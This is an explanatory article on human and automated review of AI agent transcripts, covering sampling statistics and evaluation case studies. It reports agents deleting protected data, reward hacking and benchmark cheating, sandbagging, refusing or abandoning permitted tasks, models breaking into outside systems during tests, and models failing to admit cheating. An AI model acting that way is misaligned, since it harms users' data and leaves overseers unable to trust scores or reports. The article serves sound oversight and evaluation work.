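# Human Review of AI Agent Transcripts: Sampling, Cost and the Detection of Rare Failures

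## What is an agent transcript, and what does a human reviewer look for?

An AI agent is a system, built around a language model, that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a command line or a web browser. A run is one attempt by one agent at one task, and a transcript is the record of that run. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, produces thousands of transcripts. UK AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* lists the usual contents of a transcript as the task instruction, the agent's own messages, the tool calls it makes and the outputs those tools return. Many transcripts also include a chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts or answers. OpenAI's *Trace grading* calls the same record a trace, and researchers also use "trajectory" or "log".

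A reviewer is a person who reads transcripts and judges what happened in them. A monitor is an automated checker, either a fixed rule or another language model, that scores transcripts or flags them for attention. Both exist because the end of a run can mislead. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a 2026 guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, distinguishes the transcript from the outcome using the example of a flight-booking agent. The agent may end by saying that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

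### A short run, step by step

Suppose an engineer asks a coding agent to fix a small bug in a program that adds up monthly invoices. The total is one cent too low, which makes a test fail. Before the task, the agent receives a system message containing the operator's standing instructions. These allow changes anywhere in the project except in a folder named "archive", which holds the only copy of last year's invoices.

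The model first reasons that a one-cent gap is probably a rounding error, so it should check the rounding function. It then issues a tool call to open the relevant file, and the tool output is the file's text. This cycle of reasoning, call and output repeats until the run ends. The agent changes one line and starts the tests, but the output is a disk-full error. The agent lists the largest folders, finds that "archive" takes up 40 gigabytes, reasons that old files are probably safe to clear, and deletes the folder. The tool output is blank, which is normal when such a command succeeds. The agent runs the tests again, and all 212 pass. Its final claim is that the rounding error is gone and every test passes.

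Everything in that claim is true, but the failure is one command in the middle of the run, which a reviewer who skipped the system message could mistake for routine cleanup. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe a similar real run in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*. An agent building a software project ran out of disk space and cleared the largest directory it could find. The directory held the only copy of a long experiment, so weeks of computation were lost, but the grader scored the run as solved.

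The invoice run could have gone wrong in other places too. The agent might have edited the program to return the expected total whenever it received the test's own invoices. That would be reward hacking, which means getting a good score by exploiting the task or its grader, and a reviewer would find the evidence in the text of the edit. The agent might also have said that all tests passed when two had failed, which a reviewer would catch only by comparing the claim with the last tool output. Sometimes the evidence is only in the agent's reasoning. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, point out that intent often appears in the reasoning before any action reflects it. For example, an agent might write out a plan to deliberately perform below its ability, which is called sandbagging, and then submit an answer that looks like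 an honest mistake.

Newcomers can misread a transcript in two ways. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes agents whose software passes earlier messages back to the model at each step but leaves out its earlier reasoning. A reviewer can therefore read reasoning that the model no longer had access to when it acted. The software also inserts a message in the user's role, urging the agent to continue, whenever the model fails to call a tool, so a "user" message may not come from a person.

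What counts as the failure also depends on the reviewer's definition. Rahman and colleagues had annotators mark a step as an error if the agent committed to a decision rather than just looking something up, the decision was wrong on the evidence available then, and it led away from any path that could still solve the task. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) applies a counterfactual test to failed runs. A step contains a decisive error if the run would have succeeded with that one action corrected, everything before it unchanged, and everything after it going right. The earliest such step is the critical one.

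Both definitions suit someone who wants to know why a task failed. Neither covers the deleted archive, because the task succeeded and the deletion, if anything, helped. Rahman and colleagues ran a separate safety audit for this kind of harm. A reviewer looking for harm needs a criterion for it, such as whether the agent destroyed data it had no permission to touch.

### What length changes

The transcript of the invoice run would fit on two or three pages. Transcripts of long-horizon work, meaning tasks that take an agent hours or days or would take a skilled person that long, are much longer. Models process text in tokens, pieces that average roughly three-quarters of an English word. In 2025, Transluce's *Analyzing long agent transcripts* warned that a single transcript could hold hundreds of thousands of tokens. A year later, Kirgis and colleagues described thousands of actions and millions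 of tokens. At 500 words to a page, two million tokens fill about 3,000 pages.

The step that matters may still be only one line. An engineer at Anthropic put an agent in a loop that was supposed to run forever. In one instance, the agent ended its own run with a short command that shut down the shell processes on its machine, including the one running the loop.

That failure was easy to notice, but the consequences of an error often appear much later. In *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) had people trace 1,140 failed runs back to the earliest decisive error that was still unrepaired at the end. In the median run, 48 further steps followed that error, and in 28.4% of runs more than 100 did. In one run, which involved a travel plan, the agent responsible for lodging recorded a nightly price as the total for two nights. A later check corrected a separate mistake in the food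 and activities budget but left the lodging figure unchanged. A reviewer working backwards from the finished plan would see that successful correction before reaching the lodging error.

A reviewer also can't count on the agent to point out its own mistakes. Rahman and colleagues found that after a first mistake, agents never detected the error in 38.5% of runs, so those transcripts contain no apology or change of course to search for. Both datasets consist of benchmark runs, which average 156 steps in Zhang and colleagues' data and about 30 for the coding and computer-use runs in Rahman and colleagues' data. In runs that last for days, far more text could separate an error from its effects.

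Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* gives an idea of how large agent runs can get. In August 2026 a team of Claude agents worked largely on its own for eleven days and produced a computer-checked proof about 13 million lines long. Anthropic published a few pages of excerpts from the agents' reasoning, and Claude chose most of them. In one excerpt an agent abandons a line of proof because another agent has found a mistake in it. A reviewer might need both agents' transcripts to judge that exchange in full.

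People are tempted to skim long transcripts, and sometimes skimming is sensible. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) advises reading some transcripts in full and only the start and end of others, so as to get through more of them. A reviewer who read only the start and end of the invoice run would see the rule about the archive and a truthful claim of success, but would miss the deletion.

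### Three reasons to read

People read transcripts for different purposes, and a selection that serves one purpose well can be nearly worthless for another.

One purpose of review is to check that an evaluation measured what it was meant to. An evaluation sets agents a series of tasks and scores the results, and a low score can mean that the agent erred or that the grader rejected a valid solution. Anthropic's guide recommends reading transcripts to tell which. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) says in *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* that automated tools can help evaluators find more such measurement problems as agents work for longer. It makes sense to choose suspicious runs deliberately here, because a single confirmed fault in a grader is reason enough to repair it, however rare the fault is. Dubois and colleagues suggest looking at successes that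 took very few steps, which may indicate a shortcut, and cases where a model solved hard tasks but failed easy ones.

When the goal is discovery, the reviewer has no list of failures to check for and wants variety, including long and short transcripts, different models, and passes as well as fails. UK AISI worked this way on a set of 6,390 transcripts from cybersecurity tests. Its researchers read a selection of failed attempts at ten tasks, noted whatever stood out, and then used automated searches to gauge how widespread some of those features were. This kind of reading shows what can happen but not how often, and UK AISI acknowledged that its manual review lacked a sampling procedure that would put statistical bounds on how common a feature was. The Fermat excerpts have the same limitation, since someone picked them for being notable.

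To estimate how often a known failure occurs, a reviewer needs a written definition of it, fixed in advance, and a sample in which every transcript had a known chance of selection. Suppose a reviewer reads the 50 longest transcripts in a collection and finds unauthorised deletions in ten. Long transcripts are a good place to look for deletions because long runs offer more opportunities to delete things, but for the same reason the reviewer can't assume that a fifth of all runs contain one.

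Kirgis and colleagues describe the difference as one of burden of proof. When an evaluator is looking for an agent deleting databases, a few confirmed incidents may be enough. Such events are rare and easy to verify by hand, so the evaluator should try to catch every one and tolerate false alarms. If the evaluator instead wants to know whether a behaviour affects an agent's chance of success, false alarms distort the answer as much as misses do.

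### The measures

Misses and false alarms need exact names. In an invented example, 20 of 1,000 transcripts contain an unauthorised deletion, and a human or automated checker examines all 1,000.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains the failure | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Harmless | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of all transcripts that contain the failure, in this case 20 in 1,000, or 2%. The detection rate, often called recall or sensitivity, is the share of failures that the checker catches when shown them (16 of 20, or 80%). The false positive rate is the share of harmless transcripts that the checker wrongly flags (49 of 980, or 5%). Precision is the share of flagged transcripts that contain the failure (16 of 65, or about 25%).

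In the table, three flags out of four are wrong even though the false positive rate is only 5%, because harmless transcripts outnumber the others by 49 to 1. If only 2 of the 1,000 transcripts contained a deletion, the same checker would on average flag 1.6 of them along with about 50 harmless ones, and precision would fall to 3%.

The four missed failures would be hard to count in practice, because nobody looks at unflagged transcripts unless the review plan provides for it. Dubois and colleagues therefore advise sampling unflagged transcripts too.

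Coverage is the share of failures in all the agents' activity that a review process would catch. A checker that examines everything has coverage equal to its detection rate. Suppose 1,000 transcripts contain 20 failures, and a reviewer with an 80% detection rate reads 100 of the transcripts, chosen at random. On average, the sample contains 2 failures and the reviewer catches 1.6 of them, so coverage is 1.6 out of 20, or 8%.

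The general rule takes one line of algebra. Let *N* be the number of transcripts, *p* the prevalence, *f* the share read and *d* the reviewer's detection rate. There are *pN* failures in all. A random sample contains *fpN* of them on average, and the reviewer notices *dfpN*. Dividing by *pN* leaves

coverage = *f* × *d*

Expected coverage doesn't depend on how rare the failure is or how many transcripts are in the collection. A flawless reviewer who reads a random 1% of transcripts has an expected coverage of 1%, and can raise it only by reading more. The calculation changes if the transcripts are chosen another way. If people read all the transcripts a monitor flags and no others, the monitor's detection rate replaces *f*, provided the reviewers are as good at recognising the failures it flags as any others.

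A random sample can be useful even when its coverage is low. Reviewing the 100 transcripts leaves 92% of the deletions unnoticed, but it may well show that deletions happen, and it gives a rough estimate of how often, with a margin of error that depends on the sample size. That might be enough for someone deciding whether to release an agent, but not for someone whose archive was involved in one of the 900 unreviewed runs.

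All these measures count transcripts, but transcripts vary in length. If each step independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of introducing a new failure, about 0.5% of 50-step runs will contain at least one, compared with about 39% of 5,000-step runs. A prevalence figure therefore means little without the run lengths.

### After the run or during it

Coverage also doesn't describe when the review happens. Review after the fact uses a finished transcript, so the reviewer can see how the run ended, trace a wrong figure back to its source and spend an afternoon doing so. Live monitoring follows a run still in progress and can pause or stop it. Zhang and colleagues likewise distinguish their task, which uses the complete record, from online detection, which has only the steps so far.

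In the invoice run, live monitoring could have saved the files only by catching the delete command after the agent chose it and before it ran. The monitor, whether a person or a program, would have had to connect the command with a sentence in the system message without knowing what came next. A reviewer who reads the transcript the next morning can notice the same failure more easily, but too late to prevent the deletion. The reviewer can still look for a backup, restrict the agent's permissions and check other runs for the same mistake.

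The two settings also differ in the effect of a false alarm, which wastes a reader's time after a run but can halt legitimate work during one.

Both people and machines can check an agent's work during a run or afterwards. An engineer can approve an agent's commands one at a time, and Dubois and colleagues note that automated checkers can work at either stage. But people cannot follow thousands of agents step by step, so they mostly read a sample of transcripts after the runs end. Can such reading give reliable coverage of what agents do, and how does it compare with automated monitoring?

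## What does reading transcripts reveal that scores do not?

Most agent tests end in a pass or a fail. An agent may fail because the task was too hard, because it declined to try, or because a tool it needed was broken. It may pass because it found the answer on a website. Someone who has only the scores can't tell which of these happened, and the value of reading transcripts depends on how often the difference matters. Most of the evidence comes from organisations that read transcripts of their own tests and found that some results didn't mean what they had assumed.

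### Fails that had nothing to do with ability

UK AISI's 6,390 transcripts came from nine models, released between February 2024 and May 2025, that each attempted 71 hacking challenges ten times. In each challenge the agent had to recover a secret string from a practice system and hand it in through a "submit" tool. On the usual measure, the share of challenges solved at least once, the newest model from each of the two developers scored 55%, two to four times as high as the models from early 2024.

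In the failed attempts the researchers read, one model, labelled B4, refused tasks and typed its refusals into the submit tool. Three others worked for a while and then gave up. They declared the task impossible, asked the user for help, or summed up their progress and stopped calling tools.

Simple programs could then measure what the readers had noticed. About 30% of B4's transcripts were roughly 800 messages long, and in those transcripts 95% of the model's messages were versions of the same apology and refusal. Across 710 attempts, B4 called the submit tool 60,000 times, although the tool only checks a proposed answer. A keyword search found a stock refusal phrase in 30% of B4's transcripts and 10% of those from another model, B5. It also found usage-policy warnings in 31% of B5's transcripts. Nearly a third of B4's attempts therefore gave no evidence of what the model could do, though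 UK AISI couldn't say how many more challenges it would have solved if it had tried.

The tool faults were less dramatic. The agents were supposed to call a tool in every message, but three models did so less than 75% of the time, and the automatic prompts to continue after they failed to do so used up part of their token budget. Two models hardly reasoned, even though the researchers had set their reasoning to "high".

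Giving up was harder to count because the models expressed it in many ways. The researchers had a language model check each message in a subset of transcripts for statements such as a claim that the task was unsolvable. In unsolved tasks, 20% to 60% of the messages from three of the models contained such a claim, a request for more information or instructions to the user. The researchers spot-checked these results but did not measure the error rate.

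A plot of transcript lengths would have revealed B4's 800-message refusals without anyone reading the transcripts. But the resignations had no such obvious sign, and the researchers knew to look for them because they had read some.

### Noticing a failure and counting it

A keyword search worked on B4 because the model refused in nearly the same words every time, but Dubois and colleagues describe a case where it didn't work. Models had scored unexpectedly low on Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking challenges, so researchers read some of the low-scoring runs. In several, the agent declined an important step as "too dangerous" or stopped halfway through. To estimate roughly how often this happened, the researchers searched the agents' messages for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry".

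The search found a few cases, but when the researchers checked its results by hand, they saw that models worded refusals differently, especially from one model generation to the next, and that some transcripts contained a clear refusal without any obvious keyword. A keyword search can also flag transcripts that contain no refusal, since an agent may write "sorry" after mistyping a command.

So the researchers had to decide exactly what they were counting. They defined four categories:

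- no refusal, where the agent earnestly tries to solve the task
- partial refusal, where it refuses something but still makes meaningful progress
- indirect refusal, where it avoids the task without saying so
- critical refusal, where it refuses persistently and never makes an attempt

A language model applied these labels to whole transcripts, because an agent may refuse at first and comply later. On 400 validation samples, it identified whether a refusal had occurred with an F1 score of 0.998 out of 1, a measure that combines precision and detection rate. It chose the correct label from the four options 99% of the time.

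The definition was still incomplete. While reviewing the validation results, the researchers noticed that some models abandoned a task by claiming that it was unsolvable or that the test environment was faulty. They widened "indirect refusal" to include this and reran the checker. The score of 0.998 measured agreement with the earlier definition. An automated checker can match human labels almost perfectly while both miss a form of the failure that nobody has described yet.

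Discovering a type of failure and counting how often it occurs are separate steps. Low-scoring runs are a sensible place to look for refusals, and the longest transcripts are a sensible place to look for deletions, but both are a poor basis for estimating overall rates. Reviewers define what to count by reading transcripts, and whenever further reading changes the definition, they have to restart the count.

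### Passes that the agent didn't earn

Refusals make scores too low. Cheating makes them too high, and it's harder to spot because nobody has an obvious reason to investigate a success. In 2025 CAISI searched its old evaluation transcripts for it. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluator implemented it. They report these cases, with each percentage as a lower bound:

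| Benchmark | What the agents did | Models | Share of transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | Found solutions to the challenges online | GPT-5, o3 | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | Looked up a later version of the code, with the bug already fixed | o3 | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks or wrote code that worked only for the tests | o4-mini | 0.2% |
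| CVE-Bench (known security flaws), internal version | Crashed the target server without using the flaw | five models | 4.8% |

In one CVE-Bench case, GPT-4o was supposed to send a specially crafted request that would trap the server in an endless loop. GPT-4o instead sent an endless stream of random data, the server stopped responding, and the grader recorded a success.

CAISI had run too many evaluations for people to read every transcript, so it first found the cases in the table through an automated search. *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (CAISI, 2025) describes how three language models scored each transcript against a list of known cheats, with the intended solution provided for comparison. People then confirmed every successful case. Staff had also helped shape the list, because early versions of the tool flagged far too much, such as any use of the internet.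 They read the flagged transcripts to work out which uses were legitimate.

After users of SWE-bench Verified noticed agents searching a project's stored history for future fixes, CAISI checked its own transcripts for the same behaviour. It found that Claude Opus 4 had viewed later changes, though never the fix itself. CAISI also read transcripts posted by other evaluators and learned that those evaluators ran the benchmark without internet access, while its own agents had been online.

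The instructions were partly to blame. The Cybench prompt did not forbid agents to look up solutions, and a rule on CVE-Bench was so broad that it banned research CAISI considered reasonable. CAISI rewrote the rules and took its coding tests offline. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* also warns that spot checks may miss cheating this rare. At a rate of 0.3%, a person who read 50 random Cybench transcripts would probably have seen no successful cheating.

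Cheating can be much more common than in CAISI's Cybench transcripts, where the rate was 0.3%. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) ran 22 models on 23 of the Cybench challenges. When the prompt contained no rule against cheating, 78 of the 210 successful runs involved it. Those 78 made up 15% of all runs in that condition.

The gap doesn't measure what CAISI missed, because the models Kouremetis and colleagues tested were mostly newer and had web search built into their toolset. They also disqualified a pass at any sign of cheating, while CAISI counted only runs in which the cheating produced the solution. Their experience does give a reason to take "lower bound" seriously, though. They inspected several hundred runs by hand and saw that their language-model judge was overlooking evidence in transcripts of more than 100 messages, such as a search for the secret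 string at step 200.

### Would better tests make reading unnecessary?

Kirgis and colleagues build a general argument from cases like these. People who use test scores to decide whether to release or rely on an agent must infer that the score reflects the agent's ability, that the ability will carry over to real work, and that the agent will do that work safely. Refusals and cheating undermine the first inference. On safety, they compare a coding agent that fails through a small syntax error with one that fails by deleting a whole branch of a project, and both score zero. They conclude that credible evaluation requires analyzing the transcripts.

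Its main demonstration uses τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent handles 50 customer-service requests from a simulated passenger under a written airline policy. The researchers looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, or that stronger agents failed more often than weaker ones. They then had language models judge whether the failures were deserved and checked each task by hand. Half of the 50 tasks were faulty. Nine had an expected answer that was inconsistent with the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had an error in the database or grader.

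Removing the faulty tasks raised the average score of 13 agents from 20.8% to 40.0%. The score is the share of tasks that an agent passes five times out of five. On average, the agents reliably solved about ten tasks both before the removal (20.8% of 50) and after it (40.0% of 25). The score doubled because almost none of the agents could pass the removed tasks consistently, so the increase is not evidence of a large hidden ability. The researchers' criteria covered undeserved failures but not undeserved passes, so the correction could only raise scores.

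GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar scores, but the transcripts also showed that GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in when the passenger pressed for something the policy forbade. That comparison is based on only 13 tasks and a language model's judgement.

Better benchmark design can block the shortcuts that evaluators already know about, but they need some other way to discover new ones. Kirgis and colleagues agree in principle that evaluators should build better benchmarks, but argue that nobody can foresee every shortcut, particularly as tasks get longer and agents more capable. An agent with no internet connection can't look up the answer, whether or not anyone reads its transcript. However, CAISI learned which loopholes to close by examining transcripts. In the experiment by Kouremetis and colleagues, a stern warning in the prompt cut the number of cheated passes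 from 78 to 11, and the remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the test's own files.

Others argue that outcomes are what matter, and that evaluators should not dictate the method because succeeding by an unexpected route also shows ability. Kirgis and colleagues reply that this confuses a test with real use. A test is meant to predict what an agent will do elsewhere, and a success that depended on a published answer doesn't reliably predict how the agent will do on a problem without one.

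That reply is convincing for tests. It is less convincing for work that someone can check completely, such as a computer-checked proof, which is valid no matter how the agent found it. But few tasks allow such a check, and an agent can do damage while producing a correct result. For example, the agent that fixed the invoice program passed all 212 tests after deleting the archive.

A third objection is that long transcripts are costly to read, and if language models read them, someone has to evaluate those models as well. Kirgis and colleagues answer that recognising one behaviour in a fixed text is much easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps. In their airline study, GPT-5 flagged 23 of the 25 tasks that the researchers judged faulty, but also 12 that they judged sound. This was useful for narrowing the search but would have given a poor final count of faulty tasks.

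The argument shows that the transcripts should be examined, but not that people must do all the reading. People write the criteria and check the automated labels, which may require them to read only a small part of the collection.

### Judging the finished work

Some of what a score leaves out is visible without a transcript. METR, an organisation that tests what AI agents can do, had an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 real tasks from two large open-source software projects. The projects' own developers had taken an average of 1.3 hours per task. According to METR's *Research Update* from August 2025, 38% of the agent's attempts passed the tests the developers had written. Reviewers then judged whether the project could accept the code as it stood in 15 of the submissions, no more than one per task.

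None of the 15 was good enough. Four had passed every test, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had formatting problems and three had poor documentation. One had a fault in its core function that the developers' tests had missed. The reviewers estimated that the four would take an average of 26 minutes each to fix.

These reviewers found faults by reading the finished code, which is shorter than the transcript and easier to judge for that purpose. But a reviewer can't tell from the code alone where a solution came from. In several runs the agent had found the human developer's own solution on GitHub, and a copy of it would have looked excellent to a reviewer. METR excluded those runs because of what the agent had done, regardless of the quality of its submission.

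The first study had no comparison for its result of none out of 15. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) supplied one for a different and easier set of tasks. Four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 submissions from AI agents and 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. They approved only 68% of the human-written changes. After adjusting for this, METR still found that maintainers would have turned down about half of the AI submissions that passed the tests. So the gap between test scores and human judgement is real, but human judgement is noisy too, and the 2025 result probably overstates the gap.

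### What the readers missed

None of these studies measured how many failures its human readers overlooked, and most use human judgement as the standard for everything else. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) describes how the institute tested an automated monitor on examples of cheating that people had found by hand. Such a test can estimate how much of this cheating the monitor misses, but it can't expose cheating that the people also missed.

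UK AISI reviews transcripts by hand for all the capability results it publishes, and says that to the best of its knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated them. How strong that assurance is depends on how much of the cheating reviewers catch, and nobody has published that rate. Reviewers also can't rely on models to admit to cheating. Every model in the 2026 analysis attempted to cheat at least some of the time, often without mentioning it in its chain of thought. When the researchers asked about it afterwards, the models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time.

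The airline tasks provide the nearest thing to a measurement of how many faulty tasks reviewers find, because a team at Amazon had checked the same 50 tasks separately. Kirgis and colleagues judged 25 faulty and the Amazon team 24, with 20 in common, so the Amazon team caught 80% of those that Kirgis and colleagues had found. If it also caught 80% of all the faulty tasks, there were about 30 in total, and the two teams together found 29.

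That estimate is optimistic because it assumes that every fault was equally easy to see and that neither team raised a false alarm. Some of the disagreement was probably about what counts as a fault. The teams were also checking test questions, which is a smaller job than following an agent through days of work. Nobody in these studies planted known failures in long transcripts to see how many the readers would find.

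## How many transcripts must be read to find a rare failure?

Even a reviewer who recognised every failure could miss a rare one if none of the transcripts they read contained it. This risk depends mainly on how common the failure is and how many transcripts the reviewer reads.

### The chance of meeting at least one

Let *p* be the prevalence. A transcript drawn at random is free of the failure with probability 1 − *p*. If the runs are independent of one another, *n* random transcripts are all free of it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so

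chance of meeting at least one failure = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

CAISI found a 0.3% rate of cheating on Cybench. At that rate, a reviewer who read 50 random transcripts would have a 14% chance of encountering at least one case, and would need to read about 1,000 for a 95% chance. If a failure occurs once in a thousand runs, reading 1,000 transcripts gives only a 63% chance of encountering it, because some samples of that size contain two or three failures and others contain none.

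| Prevalence | Reads for a 50% chance | Reads for a 95% chance | Reads for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 6,932 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Usually the reviewer doesn't know the prevalence. They have read *n* transcripts, found nothing, and want to know how common the failure could still be. The standard answer is the highest prevalence at which a clean sample would still turn up 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, which leaves

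*p* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the rule of three. *Missing data as data* credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who described it in 1983. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, traces discussion of it in the medical literature to 1975.

By this rule, if a reviewer reads 3,000 transcripts and finds no failures, the 95% upper bound on the prevalence is 0.1%, or up to 1,000 failures in a million runs. To lower the bound to ten failures in a million runs, the reviewer would need to read 300,000 transcripts and find no failures.

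The bound is an upper limit rather than an estimate, and those million runs may contain no failures. The drug-safety guide warns that treating 3/*n* as the frequency of a side effect can make it look more common than it is. If the reviewer finds one failure in the 3,000 transcripts, the upper bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, or 0.16%.

Estimating how often a rare failure occurs takes far more reading than finding one example. In *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, Stevenson (2021) calculates that a vet needs to test 545 cattle to estimate the prevalence of a disease to within a fifth of its true value, if that value is about 15%. By the same formula, a reviewer needs to read about 96,000 transcripts to estimate the prevalence of a 0.1% failure with the same relative precision. That is 32 times as many as the reviewer needs for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at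 least once.

### A fixed collection

The rule of three assumes an unlimited supply of runs, which suits questions about future use. But sometimes the question is about a fixed collection, such as every run from the past month. A reviewer who has read half of one knows whether that half contains the failure, so the calculation changes.

Suppose the collection has *N* transcripts, *D* of them contain the failure, and the reviewer reads *n* at random. Any one failure is outside the sample with probability 1 − *n*/*N*. All *D* are outside it with a probability of about (1 − *n*/*N*)^*D*. If the reviewer is willing to accept a probability *b* of missing them all, then

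*n* = *N* × (1 − *b*^(1/*D*))

The formula is exact for a single failure. With more than one, it slightly overstates how many transcripts must be read, because each failure outside the sample leaves fewer unread transcripts that could contain the next. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses the formula to decide how many items of nuclear material to check. In *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, Krieger and Burr found that the formula requires at most three more checks than an exact calculation in all cases relevant to such inspections.

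*IAEA Sampling Plan* (Geist, 2017), a training text from Los Alamos National Laboratory, gives the example of a power plant with 100 fuel assemblies. Anyone diverting enough uranium to matter for a weapon would have to replace at least 15 of them with dummies. For a 50% chance of catching this, the formula gives 4.5, so inspectors check five assemblies.

Five checks are enough because the thief has to falsify 15 assemblies. If only one assembly out of 100 were a dummy, the inspectors would have to check 50 for the same chance of finding it. An agent can do serious damage in a single run, so transcript reviewers may face the second case.

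Real counts of agent failures are closer to the single dummy. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts with an AI agent. Two of the incidents were single runs, and the third, involving Claude Opus 4.7, consisted of four runs of the same test, which makes six offending transcripts in all. Had people read transcripts at random instead, they would have needed to read this many:

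| Goal, with 95% probability | Random transcripts to read | Share of the collection |
|---|---|---|
| Meet at least one of the six runs | 55,000 | 39% |
| Meet at least one of the four Opus 4.7 runs | 74,000 | 53% |
| Meet one particular run | 134,000 | 95% |
| Meet all three incidents | 137,000 | 97.5% |

The third row follows from random sampling, in which a particular transcript has a 95% chance of being read only if the team reads 95% of the transcripts. A team that read 55,000 transcripts at random would have had only a 39% chance of reading the Claude Mythos 5 run, which Anthropic considers the most worrying of the six.

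For a given number of failures, reviewers must read the same share of a collection, whatever its size. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, a single run, outside the 141,000 transcripts. It then widened its automated search to about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents, seven runs in all, and no others as severe. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of those seven runs, reviewers would have to read 35% of the 481 million transcripts, or about 167 million.

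These figures assume that the searches found every offending run. If they missed some, a reader would need to read somewhat fewer transcripts to find one, and more to find them all.

### Readers who miss things

When a medical trial reports no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how many patients the researchers studied and how thoroughly they looked. It applies the rule of three only to the number of patients, but the calculation should also account for thoroughness.

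Let *s* be the reviewer's detection rate. A random transcript now produces a finding only if it contains the failure and the reviewer notices, which happens with probability *p* × *s*. Replacing *p* with *ps* in the earlier calculation gives

reads for a 95% chance of a finding ≈ 3/(*ps*)

For a failure with a prevalence of 0.1%, a perfect reviewer needs to read 3,000 transcripts, and one who notices, say, 60% of failures needs to read 5,000. Overestimating *s*, the share of failures the reviewer notices, makes a clean result look better than it is. If the reviewer assumed to notice 60% really notices only 20%, then 5,000 clean transcripts put the upper bound on prevalence at 0.3%, not 0.1%.

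In a fixed collection, the formula for *n* is also divided by the detection rate, *s*. A reviewer with a 60% detection rate would have to read about 92,000 of the 141,000 transcripts to have a 95% chance of noticing at least one of the six runs. For a 95% chance of noticing one particular run, the formula gives a number larger than the collection, because even reading every transcript would give that reviewer only a 60% chance.

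A second, independent reader would raise the detection rate from 60% to 84%, but the team can find out whether a failure occurs at all with fewer readings if one person reads each transcript. That takes 5,000 readings, whereas two readers per transcript would need about 3,600 transcripts and 7,100 readings. Double reading makes more sense when the team has run out of transcripts, or when each missed failure matters. The second reader adds little if both readers fail to recognise the same kind of failure.

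### Reading only excerpts

Nobody can read thousands of transcripts that each fill 3,000 pages, so reviewers may read only parts of each. The effect on *s* depends on how the evidence is spread through the run.

Suppose the evidence of a failure is a single passage, equally likely to be anywhere in the transcript, and the reviewer reads a random tenth of each transcript. A reviewer who would notice 60% of failures in full transcripts now notices 6%. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the number of transcripts needed rises from 5,000 to 50,000. The total amount of reading stays the same, because a tenth of 50,000 transcripts is as much text as 5,000 full ones.

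Excerpts do worse when a reviewer must see two passages to recognise a failure. In the invoice run, the deletion looked like routine cleanup to anyone who had not read the rule about the archive. If the tenth consists of scattered pieces, it has about a 1% chance of including both passages. The detection rate falls to 0.6%, and the reviewer needs 500,000 transcripts, which is ten times as much text as before. Always reading the system message, which is usually short, avoids most of that loss in the invoice example. It doesn't help when both passages are deep in the run, as when a wrong price and the plan built on it are hundreds of steps apart.

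Excerpts are a better choice when a failure repeats within a transcript. If the evidence appears in five separate places, a random tenth of the transcript has a 41% chance of including at least one of them. UK AISI's model B4 kept refusing throughout long transcripts, and almost any page of them would have revealed the refusal.

If reviewers read only fixed excerpts, such as the start and end of every transcript, their detection rate *s* can fall to zero for failures in the middle. Reading more transcripts cannot make up for this, because the number required, 3/(*ps*), grows without limit as *s* approaches zero.

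### Runs of the same task

The calculations for an endless supply of transcripts assumed that runs are independent, but evaluators usually run each task many times. If something about a task provokes a failure, the failure will tend to appear in several runs of that task and in no runs of most other tasks. Four of Anthropic's six offending runs came from one test, and in all four the agent attacked the same target.

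Suppose one task in 100 has a flaw that leads agents to delete files in 10% of runs, and no other task ever does. The overall prevalence is 0.1%, so 3,000 independent transcripts would give a 95% chance of meeting a deletion. The reviewer's chances depend on how many tasks those 3,000 transcripts come from:

| Tasks | Runs read per task | Chance of meeting a deletion |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 | 95% |
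| 300 | 10 | 86% |
| 30 | 100 | 26% |

In the bottom row, the reviewer will almost certainly see the deletions if any of the 30 tasks has the flaw, but there is a 74% chance that none does. Another hundred runs of the same 30 tasks would barely raise the chance of finding the flaw.

Survey statisticians summarise this loss with the design effect. If a sample contains *m* runs of each task and *r* is the correlation between runs of the same task, then

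design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*

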